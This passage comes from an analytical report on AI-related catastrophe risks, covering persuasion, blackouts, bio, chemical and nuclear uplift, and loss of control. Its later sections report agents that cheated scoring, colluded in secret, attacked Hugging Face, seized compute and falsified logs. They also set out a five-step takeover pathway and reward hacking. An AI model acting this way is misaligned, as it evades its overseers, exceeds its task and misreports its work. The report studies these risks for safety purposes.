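expected person-days under dictatorship, compared with 700 million person-days without power in GovAI's $100 billion blackout. Someone who thinks a day without power is three times as bad as a day under dictatorship would rank the blackout as worse. Someone who thinks the two are equally bad would rank the manipulation as worse. Researchers could measure the blackout, but they could hardly detect a change of one percentage point in the chance of dictatorship, because a country either becomes one or doesn't.

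Losing power and communications is worse if we measure harm by the deaths and costs that people can quickly count and trace to a cause. Manipulation could do more lasting political damage, but nobody has shown that AI persuasion has done so.

### Should slow harms count less?

In its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI gave less priority to slow harms that people could correct. It tracked a dangerous capability only if its harms were "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people would feel them at once or have no feasible way to fix them. It tracked biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself, but it had stopped tracking persuasion. Fortune (2025) reported that some critics objected.

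Such a rule is reasonable because slow harms leave more time to respond. If a rumour slowly reduces vaccination, health officials have time to intervene before most deaths occur, whereas a patient whose ventilator stops in a blackout may have only minutes. But under OpenAI's rule, a slow harm still qualifies if nobody can correct it, so the dispute is about whether people can correct the effects of manipulation.

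*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the policy, accepts that a company can reasonably leave out harms that society can deal with as they arise. It argues that persuasion may not be one of them, because people under its influence would be persuaded not to undo it. For example, a voter persuaded that every court and newspaper lies won't trust them when they expose the deception.

This reply can be put into a simple formula. If people have the same chance c of correcting a harm each year, the harm lasts 1/c years on average. If it does d of damage a year, then

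expected total damage = d ÷ c

With a 50% chance of correction each year, the harm lasts two years on average. If manipulation lowers that chance to 5%, the harm lasts twenty years on average, and the total damage is ten times as large.

There is little evidence that AI can lower c this far. In experiments, most of AI's effect on opinions faded without anyone trying to reverse it, and studies of recent elections found no strong effects. Dictatorships show that c can become very low, but they use censorship and police as well as persuasion.

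The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in 2002 that near-term choices may make a catastrophe inevitable even if it takes a long time to unfold (quoted in *Gradual Disempowerment*, 2025). If he is right, the chance to correct some slow harms may end before most people notice them, which is an argument for acting early.

OpenAI could also have left out persuasion for other reasons. It required tests that closely track a capability's potential for severe harm. A test of a chatbot's persuasiveness can't do this well, because it doesn't measure how many people the chatbot reaches. OpenAI also required the harm to be "net new", meaning impossible with tools available in about 2021, when propagandists could already mislead millions of people. But a harm also counted as new if AI made it possible for a different kind of actor or at a much lower cost, so manipulation by a small group running thousands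 of convincing fake personas might qualify.

Requiring good measurements of a risk helps a company avoid expensive safeguards against imaginary dangers. But it also draws attention to dangers that are easy to test, such as hacking, and away from political harms that may be just as large. A company can decide not to track persuasion because nobody can measure its risk well, but that doesn't mean the risk is small.

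### Could false messages cause a blackout?

Manipulation could also cause an infrastructure failure directly. *How weaponizing disinformation can bring down a city's power grid* (Raman, AlShebli and colleagues, 2020) examines whether someone could black out a city without hacking anything, by sending households a false offer of cheap electricity when demand is high. If enough people responded by charging electric cars and running appliances, local power lines could overload and disconnect.

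The researchers surveyed 5,124 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant saw a message offering a 50% discount. The message came from a stranger or a friend, and some versions required clicking a link. Participants rated how likely they were to change when they used electricity, and most also rated how likely they were to forward the message. Messages without a link persuaded more people to act.

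People often overstate what they would do, so Raman and colleagues converted the ratings into probabilities in three ways. A rating of 5 out of 10 became a 50% chance in the simplest version, 25% in a more cautious one and 12.5% in the most cautious. They simulated a population of one million in which 10% to 30% of people received the message first and could each forward it to up to three friends. Between 3.2% and 26.8% of the simulated population acted on it, depending on the assumptions.

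The team then simulated London's local grid. Detailed data on the network are not public, so they modelled it with imaginary power lines running along the city's roads from nine main substations. In the main version, a line disconnected if its peak load rose more than 10% above normal, cutting off every building further along it. The table gives the results when 20% of households had electric cars and 17% of people acted on the message.

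| Extra load a line could carry above its normal peak | Consumers who lost power |
|---|---|
| 10% | 35.4% |
| 15% | 5.9% |
| 20% | 1.4% |

The size of the blackout therefore depends heavily on the lines' spare capacity. Raman and colleagues describe the 10% case as a heavily loaded grid, so it isn't a forecast for an ordinary evening. They found that upgrading the lines several years ahead of the growth in electric cars would limit the blackout to fewer than 20% of residents, even if everyone acted on the message.

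The survey is another weakness, because the participants knew they were answering questions and had no real electricity bill at stake. The simulation also treated every building as a home and left out people who warn their friends that the offer is fake. The researchers also assumed that the grid company would not respond. They argue that extra generation wouldn't relieve an overloaded local line, and that a company forced to cut demand would probably cut off homes first. Other assumptions could make the estimate too low, since one post on social media can reach hundreds of people instead of the three assumed.

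Even a successful attack of this kind would probably fall far short of a catastrophe. If 35.4% of London's roughly nine million people lost power for six hours, the total would be about 800,000 person-days without power, less than 4% of the total for the Iberian blackout. The message also doesn't require AI, because everyone can receive the same few words. The limiting factors are how heavily loaded the lines are and whether the sender can reach a large share of the city before officials warn the public.

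### Rumours during real outages

During an outage, people want to know what happened but have few ways to find out. *How to Detect Information Voids Using Longitudinal Data from Social Media* (2026) describes such gaps between the demand for information and the supply as good conditions for misinformation.

During the Iberian blackout of April 2025, fact-checkers found the first false claim 23 minutes after the power failed, according to Maldita.es' *Disinformation about the blackout went around the world*. It was a fake CNN article claiming that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, had blamed a Russian cyberattack. Euronews (2025) reported that Alvise Pérez, a member of the European Parliament, was among those who spread it. The Commission and CNN Portugal denied the story, but it kept circulating in several languages.

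Established news organisations also spread mistakes. That afternoon CNN Portugal, the BBC and Sky News reported that a "rare atmospheric phenomenon" had caused the blackout. The supposed source, Portugal's grid operator, denied saying this. Many Spaniards were listening to car radios by then, and EU DisinfoLab describes a radio host repeating a similar claim to listeners who had no internet to check it. Menos Fios' *Russian cyberattack is hypothesis behind blackout that affected Europe* reports that researchers at the Lisbon university ISCTE thought poor official communication in the first hours had contributed to the problem.

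Later claims were more political. Many posts blamed Spain's and Portugal's move to renewable energy, as the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Left in the Dark* (2026) describes. These posts exaggerated a real factor, since wind and solar plants were only part of the problem the official investigation found. *Disinformation During a Crisis* (2025), by CAAD, a coalition that campaigns against climate disinformation, reports that, with one partial exception, none of the hundreds of speculative or false posts it found carried a fact-check or warning label.

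There is no evidence that these rumours prolonged the blackout or killed anyone. Engineers could restart power stations whatever the public believed about the cause.

Rumours can do more harm when rescue workers need the public's cooperation. In September 2024 Hurricane Helene killed at least 246 people in the United States, left millions without power and knocked out mobile phone service. Afterwards, people spread false claims that anyone who accepted federal aid could lose their land, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FEMA resumes door-to-door visits in North Carolina after threats tied to disinformation* (2024). FEMA, the federal disaster agency, paused its door-to-door visits in parts of North Carolina because of threats.

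One of the reports that alarmed the rescuers was unreliable. FEMA advised federal workers to leave Rutherford County after a message that soldiers had met an "armed militia" hunting FEMA staff (Los Angeles Times, *FEMA workers change some hurricane recovery efforts in North Carolina*, 2024). Police arrested one armed man and concluded he had acted alone. FEMA's head, Deanne Criswell, said online rumours were demoralising staff and volunteers, and called the disinformation the worst she had seen (ABC News, *As FEMA prepares for Hurricane Milton, it battles rumors surrounding Helene recovery*). It isn't clear how many people went without help because of the interruption.

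None of these false claims needed AI. AI could add convincing fake recordings of officials ordering an evacuation or telling people that help had been cancelled, though a blackout would stop many people from receiving them.

### Could the harms compound into something worse?

Two philosophers argue that harms like these could build on one another until they cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential. That is a far higher threshold than $100 billion or a million deaths.

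*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a sudden catastrophe, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, with accumulative risk, in which AI causes many smaller disruptions that weaken institutions, markets and trust. Eventually another shock triggers a collapse from which civilisation can't recover. The paper compares this to climate change, in which each emission does little damage by itself.

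Her scenario is set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made reasoned public debate almost impossible, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and surveillance is everywhere. An AI-driven cyberattack then knocks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, and years of disinformation have left people too divided to restore order. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Manipulation does much of its damage in this scenario by making it harder to recover from the blackout.

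But a blackout across three continents would be a catastrophe even in a healthy society, so the scenario doesn't test Kasirzadeh's claim that accumulated damage could let a modest shock bring down civilisation. Testing that claim would require comparing how the same shock affects a healthy society and a weakened one.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She answers that today's world is much more connected, and cites COVID-19, which disrupted economies everywhere within months. The pandemic supports her point about how fast disruption spreads, but trade and travel resumed, which is evidence of recovery. She also considers the objection that nobody could predict the effects of so many interacting harms, and replies that the complexity is realistic and that governments should monitor for early signs of instability. She acknowledges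 that researchers still need to validate models of these interactions against historical data and experiments.

*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) makes a similar argument in three steps. AI causes several kinds of harm, including disinformation, cyberattacks and unemployment. These harms form a "polycrisis", a group of crises that make one another worse, so they do much more damage together than they would separately. The combined damage then becomes large enough to cause an existential catastrophe.

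As an example of the second step, suppose a blackout alone would kill 100 people and rumours alone would kill nobody. If the rumours drive away rescue workers during the blackout and 130 people die, the interaction accounts for 30 of the deaths.

Bales suggests that the harms interact mainly by reducing society's capacity to respond. Disinformation makes it harder to agree on what has gone wrong, and repeated disasters exhaust hospitals and officials. Inequality can cause unrest while protecting the wealthy from the consequences, which gives them less reason to act. In the earlier formula, all of these could lower c for many harms at once. A small loss of trust might then do more damage by slowing responses to other problems than it does directly.

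Bales claims only that this is plausible enough to investigate, and he acknowledges that disinformation campaigns have probably had little effect on election results so far. He also deliberately focuses on cases where AI's harms outweigh its benefits, so his argument can't show whether AI raises the overall risk. One crisis can also make a society better prepared for the next. After the 2003 blackout, for example, the United States made its grid reliability standards mandatory.

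Neither philosopher has measured how strongly one harm worsens another. Researchers could start by comparing how quickly similar places with different levels of trust in officials recover from similar outages. They would also need to follow those places for years, because one slow recovery doesn't show that the next will be even slower.

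## How far do biological, chemical and nuclear catastrophes depend on AI?

A pandemic or a nuclear war could kill a million people directly, while manipulation and blackouts would probably have to last for years, or help start a war, to kill that many.

For weapons of mass destruction, the knowledge stage of the chain includes both written knowledge and practical skill. AI readily supplies written knowledge, helps less with practical skill, and can't supply materials by itself. The limiting factor differs between biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and so does how much AI can help.

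### Pandemics without AI

COVID-19 killed at least 20 million people, according to *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (2023). *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) cites an estimate that a pandemic like COVID-19 has about a 2% chance of occurring naturally in any year, and one like the 1918 influenza about 1%. At the 2% rate, the chance of at least one COVID-like pandemic in twenty years is about a third. A pandemic that kills more than a million people therefore has a p₀ well above zero.

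Infectious disease can pass such a high threshold from a small start because it spreads by itself. If each infected person infects two others, a single case leads to more than a million new cases in the twentieth round of infection. A deliberate release could in principle do the same. Governments worked on biological weapons long before AI, and the Soviet Union's secret programme employed tens of thousands of people.

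Different factors limit states and individuals. A policy analysis summarised in ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) concludes that governments may be able to stop a lone attacker by cutting off information and materials, but must mostly rely on deterrence against a state. AI that teaches biology could help a lone attacker a great deal but hardly help a state that already employs biologists.

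### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Early tests found that AI had little effect. In one, the research institute RAND had 15 teams plan a biological attack on paper, some with a chatbot from the summer of 2023 and some with only the internet. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports that the plans did not differ significantly in how workable they were. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (December 2024) concluded that the evidence available at the time did not support popular concerns.

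The models soon improved, and METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, notes that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. But answering such questions is not the same as carrying out an experiment.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with physical laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Nobody taught either group the techniques. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing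 a virus not known to cause disease, which together stand in for the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Because so few people finished, the difference could easily be due to chance, so the team also pooled the results of all five tasks in the trial. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). AI may therefore have lowered the success rate somewhat, or more than doubled it.

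People with AI did make more progress before failing. They were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked and successfully grew cells about six days sooner.

The trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of finishing the core tasks. It also covered only part of the process, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and let participants treat the tasks separately. A real attacker would have to set up a laboratory, obtain everything and combine the steps without attracting attention. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, since both the models and people's skill at using them are improving.

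Attackers may also get less help than the participants did, because the models in the trial had no safety classifiers, which are programs that detect and block dangerous requests. Anthropic's public model Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, blocks most biology research tasks, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Classifiers don't protect against an open model that people can run on their own computers.

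### Was the obstacle skill or bad advice?

One explanation for the result is tacit knowledge, know-how that people gain by doing a task and find hard to put into words. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show how a technique should look.

Another explanation is that the AI was often wrong. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks for the DNA task. Before the physical work, participants had to choose the right pieces and method, a computational problem that needs no manual skill. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly because the correct pieces were among those they requested. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used the right pieces and method in their last attempt.

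Twelve people in the AI group completed the DNA task, which is 21% of 56 but 41% of 29, so the physical work may have been less of an obstacle than it first seemed. If all 60 people who requested materials had received correct advice and succeeded at the 41% rate, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, since the people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make the mistakes that misled the participants, so a repeat of the trial could well find a larger effect.

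Rodriguez and his co-authors come from RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. Mak and several SecureBio colleagues go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), arguing that the simplest ways to misuse biology require only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak safeguard. The trial partly supports them, because more than half of the novices without AI learned to grow cells. But most failed to complete the whole sequence, even though they had the equipment and materials.

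The effect of AI on written and computer work is much clearer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, reports a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. The review suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than complete beginners because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

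Automation may eventually also reduce the need for manual skill. According to NTI's *Risky Business*, a report on AI and biology, remote-controlled laboratories remove the need for years of hands-on training, and AI may be able to run entire experiments without people within a decade. If so, access to such a laboratory could become a more important limit than skill.

### Known weapons and new ones

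Anthropic sets separate thresholds for AI models that help people make known chemical or biological weapons and those that help invent new ones. A model passes the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, a known weapon with potentially catastrophic effects. It passes the second, CB-2, if a well-funded team developing a new weapon could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit.

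In its September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but judges that it falls short of CB-2. The CB-1 classification is a precaution, because Anthropic says it is difficult to be fully confident that any model passes that threshold. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on a virology test on which experts average about 0.22. This is strong evidence of virology knowledge, but o3 had also beaten experts on virology questions, and AI later made little measurable difference to novices in the laboratory.

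For the second threshold, Anthropic asked specialists to develop attack scenarios with Mythos 5.1 and rate its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. No expert has given any of the company's models a 4, the level of a world-leading specialist. Mythos 5.1 rarely produced new ideas, made overconfident plans and presented guesses as figures. Experts often caught its errors, but people who did not know how to challenge it carried them into their later work.

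Anthropic reached the same two conclusions about a later model in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5. It was less sure about Mythos 5, released in June, and called its CB-2 decision on that model "a much less clear judgment" than earlier ones. A model can speed up a capable team's work even if it can't replace the best specialist, and Anthropic thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

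These ratings are the developer's own and depend on a few experts. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial of whether a novice could plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus better with the company's Beam model than with Kimi K3, an existing open model. The trial had no statistically significant result and involved no laboratory work. Even a larger trial with Kimi K3 as the baseline couldn't show how much AI as a whole adds.

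Evidence from real use also suggests a risk from people who already have training. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported biological weapons development (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, 2026). Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase* reports five such cases. One involved planned experiments that could have helped a virus spread more easily among mammals. Laboratories also do similar work to prepare for pandemics, so the requests don't prove that the scientists meant harm. Filippa Lentzos of King's College London told The Guardian that in such cases AI amplifies existing expertise.

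People have started every known biological weapons project so far. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that an AI agent has begun one by itself.

New biological designs may not require advanced AI. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* describes how researchers used Evo, a family of models trained on genetic sequences, to design 16 working viruses that infect bacteria. Evo is a specialised tool, and a fairly small model can do such work if it is trained on the right data. Limits on general-purpose AI would therefore not prevent people from creating new designs this way. It would still take a skilled team to know what to ask such a tool for, and to make and test the design.

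The evidence suggests that AI currently gives the most help to people who have some scientific training but lack a particular specialism. It helps complete beginners mainly with knowledge and planning, and it saves experts time. At all three levels of expertise, a deliberate biological catastrophe is AI-assisted rather than dependent on AI, because states could attempt one without it.

### Forecasts of the yearly risk

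The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters about human-caused epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people. The median expert gave a 0.3% chance of one in 2028. This rose to 1.5% if AI matched the best team of virologists on a troubleshooting test, so AI would then account for four-fifths of the risk. o3 had already matched the team by April 2025, though most participants didn't expect AI to do so until after 2030.

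On a literal reading, the forecast should then have risen to 1.5%. But when Parry, Williams and colleagues later surveyed 77 forecasters in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the median chance for 2028 was still 0.3%. The two groups contained different people, and the later question also counted outbreaks that cost $1 trillion. Still, the first group may have taken the test score as a sign of practical help that AI could not yet give.

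Before seeing the results of the novice trial, the later group expected 27% of the people with AI to complete the core tasks, about five times the actual share. The virologists among them expected 40%. After learning the results, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the outbreak risk to 0.2%.

Parry and colleagues had also asked what the forecasters would think if a repeat of the trial found much more help from AI.

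| Novices with AI who complete the core tasks | Median chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.3% |

The risk rises more slowly than the success rate, which makes sense if much of the risk does not come from novices. Suppose laboratory accidents and skilled attackers account for 0.2 percentage points of the 0.3%, and novices for 0.1. If novices became five times as successful, the total would be 0.7%. At ten times, it would be 1.2%, close to the forecasters' answer. The forecasters did not give this breakdown, but it fits their numbers, and it implies that AI could raise the risk from novices tenfold while raising the total about fourfold.

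Even 1.5% a year is less than the 2% estimate for a natural pandemic like COVID-19, which killed about 200 times as many people as the forecast's threshold. Natural disease remains the larger risk on these estimates, although a deliberately chosen or altered disease could be worse than a natural one.

The experts also thought safeguards could remove most of the increase. Their median forecast was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus, and 0.4% if there were also stronger protections on AI models and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders.

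Forecasts for higher thresholds vary much more. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) examines forecasts of the chance that a genetically engineered pandemic will kill more than 1% of humanity, about 80 million people, within a five-year period before 2100. The median biology expert put the chance at 10.25%, higher than the figure from about nine in ten superforecasters. Nobody can check such forecasts against past events, because no such pandemic has happened.

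### Chemical weapons and Aum Shinrikyo

Chemical weapons don't spread from person to person, so to harm twice as many people in the same way, an attacker has to make and release about twice as much of the chemical. The deadliest attacks have therefore required armies. A chemical attack by Iraqi government aircraft killed up to about 5,000 people in the town of Halabja in 1988, and gas killed about 90,000 soldiers in the whole of the First World War.

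Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, made the most ambitious known attempt by a private group to make and use chemical and biological weapons. In the early 1990s it had thousands of members, including trained scientists, and assets estimated at hundreds of millions of dollars or more. It built a plant to make nerve agent by the tonne, but the plant never worked as intended, and leaks drew complaints from neighbours. In March 1995, expecting a police raid, members hurriedly made a small batch and released it on the Tokyo subway. The attack killed 14 people, one of whom died of her injuries 25 years later, and harmed thousands more. The cult's earlier attempts to use biological weapons caused no known deaths.

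Aum had intent, money and scientific education, but it failed to produce and spread a chemical on the scale it wanted while keeping the work secret. A group like this is closer to Anthropic's "well-resourced" attacker than to a novice. An AI adviser might have helped its chemists solve some technical problems, but advice would not have built a reliable factory or kept the police away. Aum's failure is limited evidence about other groups, since a more patient one might have done better.

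AI's most striking result in chemistry has been in design. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers reversed the goal of a specialised drug-discovery system, which then proposed a list of 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours. Known chemical weapons are already deadly enough for mass murder, so new designs do little for an attacker who can't produce or spread the old ones.

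General-purpose models may help with more of the process. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 assisted with chemical weapons development in Anthropic's tests. Of three chemistry experts who rated Mythos 5.1, two compared its help to that of a knowledgeable specialist, while the third found it nearly useless. AI could plausibly help a small group with some training in chemistry to kill or injure more than 50 people. The main obstacle to killing a million people is producing and delivering chemical weapons on a military scale, and so far AI does little to make that easier.

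### Nuclear weapons and fissile material

A nuclear bomb needs fissile material, which is uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Less than 1% of natural uranium is the type a bomb requires, so a country must either concentrate that type in a large industrial plant or make plutonium in a reactor and extract it. Both methods take years and specialised equipment, and international inspectors and intelligence agencies watch for them.

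The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, spent more than 80% of its money on producing fissile material and only about 4% on Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the weapons. In the 1960s, the US government asked a few newly qualified physicists to design a bomb without secret information, and they produced a credible one. For about sixty years, therefore, basic design knowledge has not been the main obstacle to building a bomb.

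If a group already has a 50% chance of producing a working nuclear weapon design, perfect design advice from AI could at most double the risk from that group. The advice would add no risk if the group never got the fissile material. The group could steal the material instead of producing it, and AI could help thieves deceive staff or break into a site's computers, but they would still have to get past guards and carry the material away.

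AI could be more useful to a government that is already building enrichment plants or reactors, because it could help the government's engineers solve problems faster. The government would still have to build the facilities and accept the risk of sanctions or attack. For terrorists and other private groups, AI adds very little at any level of skill unless they can obtain fissile material.

Countries that already have nuclear weapons don't need AI to cause a catastrophe. Nine countries together have about 12,000 warheads, and two early bombs killed more than 100,000 people in Japan in 1945. Deterrence and political choice prevent a nuclear war that would kill millions, so its p₀ is above zero no matter how little AI can help someone build a bomb.

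### AI in nuclear warning and command

AI could also contribute to an unplanned nuclear war. Martin, in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, warns that automated command systems could cause unintended escalation by miscalculating or by weakening deterrence. He rates such scenarios by intuition, so they show how a war might start but not how likely it is.

False alarms occurred long before advanced AI. In 1979 a training program made American computers display a large Soviet attack. In 1983 sunlight on clouds caused a Soviet satellite system to report incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning false and reported it as a malfunction.

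AI could make such warnings more accurate but also make people less likely to question them. Suppose a country has two serious false alarms a year, and its officers fail to recognise one in 10,000 as false. It would act on a false alarm about once in 5,000 years. If AI halves the number of false alarms, but officers trust it too much and miss one in 1,000, the country would act on one about once in 1,000 years, making an accidental war five times as likely. If officers remained as careful as before, AI would halve the risk.

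Even an AI system that makes no mistakes could weaken deterrence. Governments hide missiles on submarines and mobile launchers so that they can retaliate after an attack. If a government thinks its rival can use AI to find these missiles, it may launch them in a crisis rather than risk losing them.

The danger from automated nuclear command does not depend on advanced AI, because simpler software can also raise alarms or pass on orders. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a partly automatic system called Perimeter to transmit launch orders if an attack killed its leaders. The danger also does not depend on how much AI helps a terrorist or a novice, since only governments with nuclear weapons can connect AI to them. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement would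 still allow a leader to decide within minutes, based on an AI system's report that missiles are on the way.

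## Which catastrophes cannot happen without advanced AI?

Pandemics and nuclear wars can kill millions of people whether or not AI exists. Four other dangers depend on AI doing something nobody could do without it. AI systems might pursue aims of their own and resist correction. A small group might seize power by using AI in place of the people whose cooperation it would otherwise need. People might slowly lose influence as institutions stop depending on them. AI might also speed up AI research, which could make the other three more likely, though it isn't a catastrophe in itself.

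| Danger | What AI would have to do | What else would have to be true |
|---|---|---|
| AI resists correction | Plan over long periods, break into computers and hide from its operators | Access to important systems, weak security, a steady supply of computing power |
| A small group seizes power | Replace soldiers, officials and workers, and obey the group | Control of the AI, armed machines, no rival with equally good AI |
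| People gradually lose influence | Do most work better or more cheaply than people | Companies and governments hand the work over and lose the means to take it back |
| AI research speeds itself up | Design and test better AI with little human help | Chips, electricity, money and a developer willing to continue |

### AI systems that resist correction

Developers train AI by rewarding results, so a system can learn to get the reward in ways they did not intend. In the lectures *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Paul Christiano, an AI researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, argues that models trained this way increasingly cheat and lie to get high scores. Penalising the cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly.

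An AI can pursue almost any aim better if it keeps running and has more resources. An AI told to keep a website online, for example, might do so more reliably if it locked out the staff who could turn it off. It wouldn't need to be conscious or hostile to do this. But as Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, whether a system behaves this way depends on its design and the constraints around it, so a capable AI won't necessarily seek power.

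Researchers disagree about when such behaviour becomes loss of control. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) found that some definitions require AI more intelligent than people, while others require only a "sufficiently capable machine". Some also require that people have no clear way to regain control. The team proposed three degrees of loss of control. A "deviation" does limited harm and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as human extinction.

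Stix and colleagues also stress conditions outside the AI, such as where people use it, what tools it can use and what it is permitted to do. A model that drafts instructions for a water company's engineers can do less damage than the same model with direct control of the pumps. They expect some malfunctions even if developers learn to give AI the right aims, so an AI with dangerous access could cause a disaster without any aim of its own.

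METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it highly robust against security measures and monitoring. It expected this to change substantially within months.

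### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. In each task, an agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve hidden data as proof. Some of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

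ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw. Agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered they could leave messages for one another in a shared software store, although OpenAI had intended to keep the agents isolated. In less than a week, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours the agents had found a way to produce the correct answer to any task. But in their written reasoning, they assumed that the scoring system would also check the record of their work and reject answers obtained by cheating. They tried to get around this check, which OpenAI had not set up, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

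The agents cooperated far more than anyone had intended. One agent gave out roughly a tenth of all the work assignments while it was active. Others ended their own runs to get information for the group, and so failed their own tasks. Of 533 agents already active on the message board when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined the attack, although they recognised in their reasoning that it was outside their task. The team also found that about 7% of the agents' records had been falsified in places, showing one command when the agent had run another. The falsifications it found were small tests and easy to spot.

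The attack still fell short of loss of control because people could stop it. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, and OpenAI later deactivated the main model involved. The agents were also trying to get a passing score, and there is no sign that they sought lasting independence. In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) writes that they "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". Christiano thinks the incident followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover, and that the main things missing were an ambition to take over completely and a view of people as obstacles to overcome.

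Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, calls such incidents "significant loss of control events" in Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. He notes that the agents also took over a large part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure. That intrusion continued after 13 July, and OpenAI detected suspicious activity only on 19 July. A United Nations scientific panel defines loss of control as when people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The incident arguably met that definition for the several days in which OpenAI did none of these things. It doesn't meet a definition that requires people to try to stop the AI and fail.

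Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, gives a more alarming personal view in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). Compared with the cheating known six months earlier, she writes, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover. She describes how agents might go the rest of the way:

1. They set up a hidden deployment inside an AI company.
2. They weaken the systems that are supposed to detect it.
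3. They bring newer, more capable models into the group.
4. They gain control of the company as it hands over more of its work.
5. They seize military power once governments depend on the same AI.

Cotra expected agents to be capable of the first step within about six months. The July incident is good evidence that agents can organise themselves and disregard the limits of a task. It is weaker evidence about the later steps. The agents weren't trying hard to hide from people, so stopping them is little evidence that people could stop agents that were. The investigation also did not cover the intrusion into OpenAI's systems after 13 July. OpenAI had also asked the agents to hack and had switched off some safeguards for the test.

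### Seizing power with few supporters

People who try to seize a government need many others to obey them. In August 1991, Soviet officials detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. Elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. In Germany in 1920, a general strike and uncooperative civil servants ended the Kapp Putsch in less than a week.

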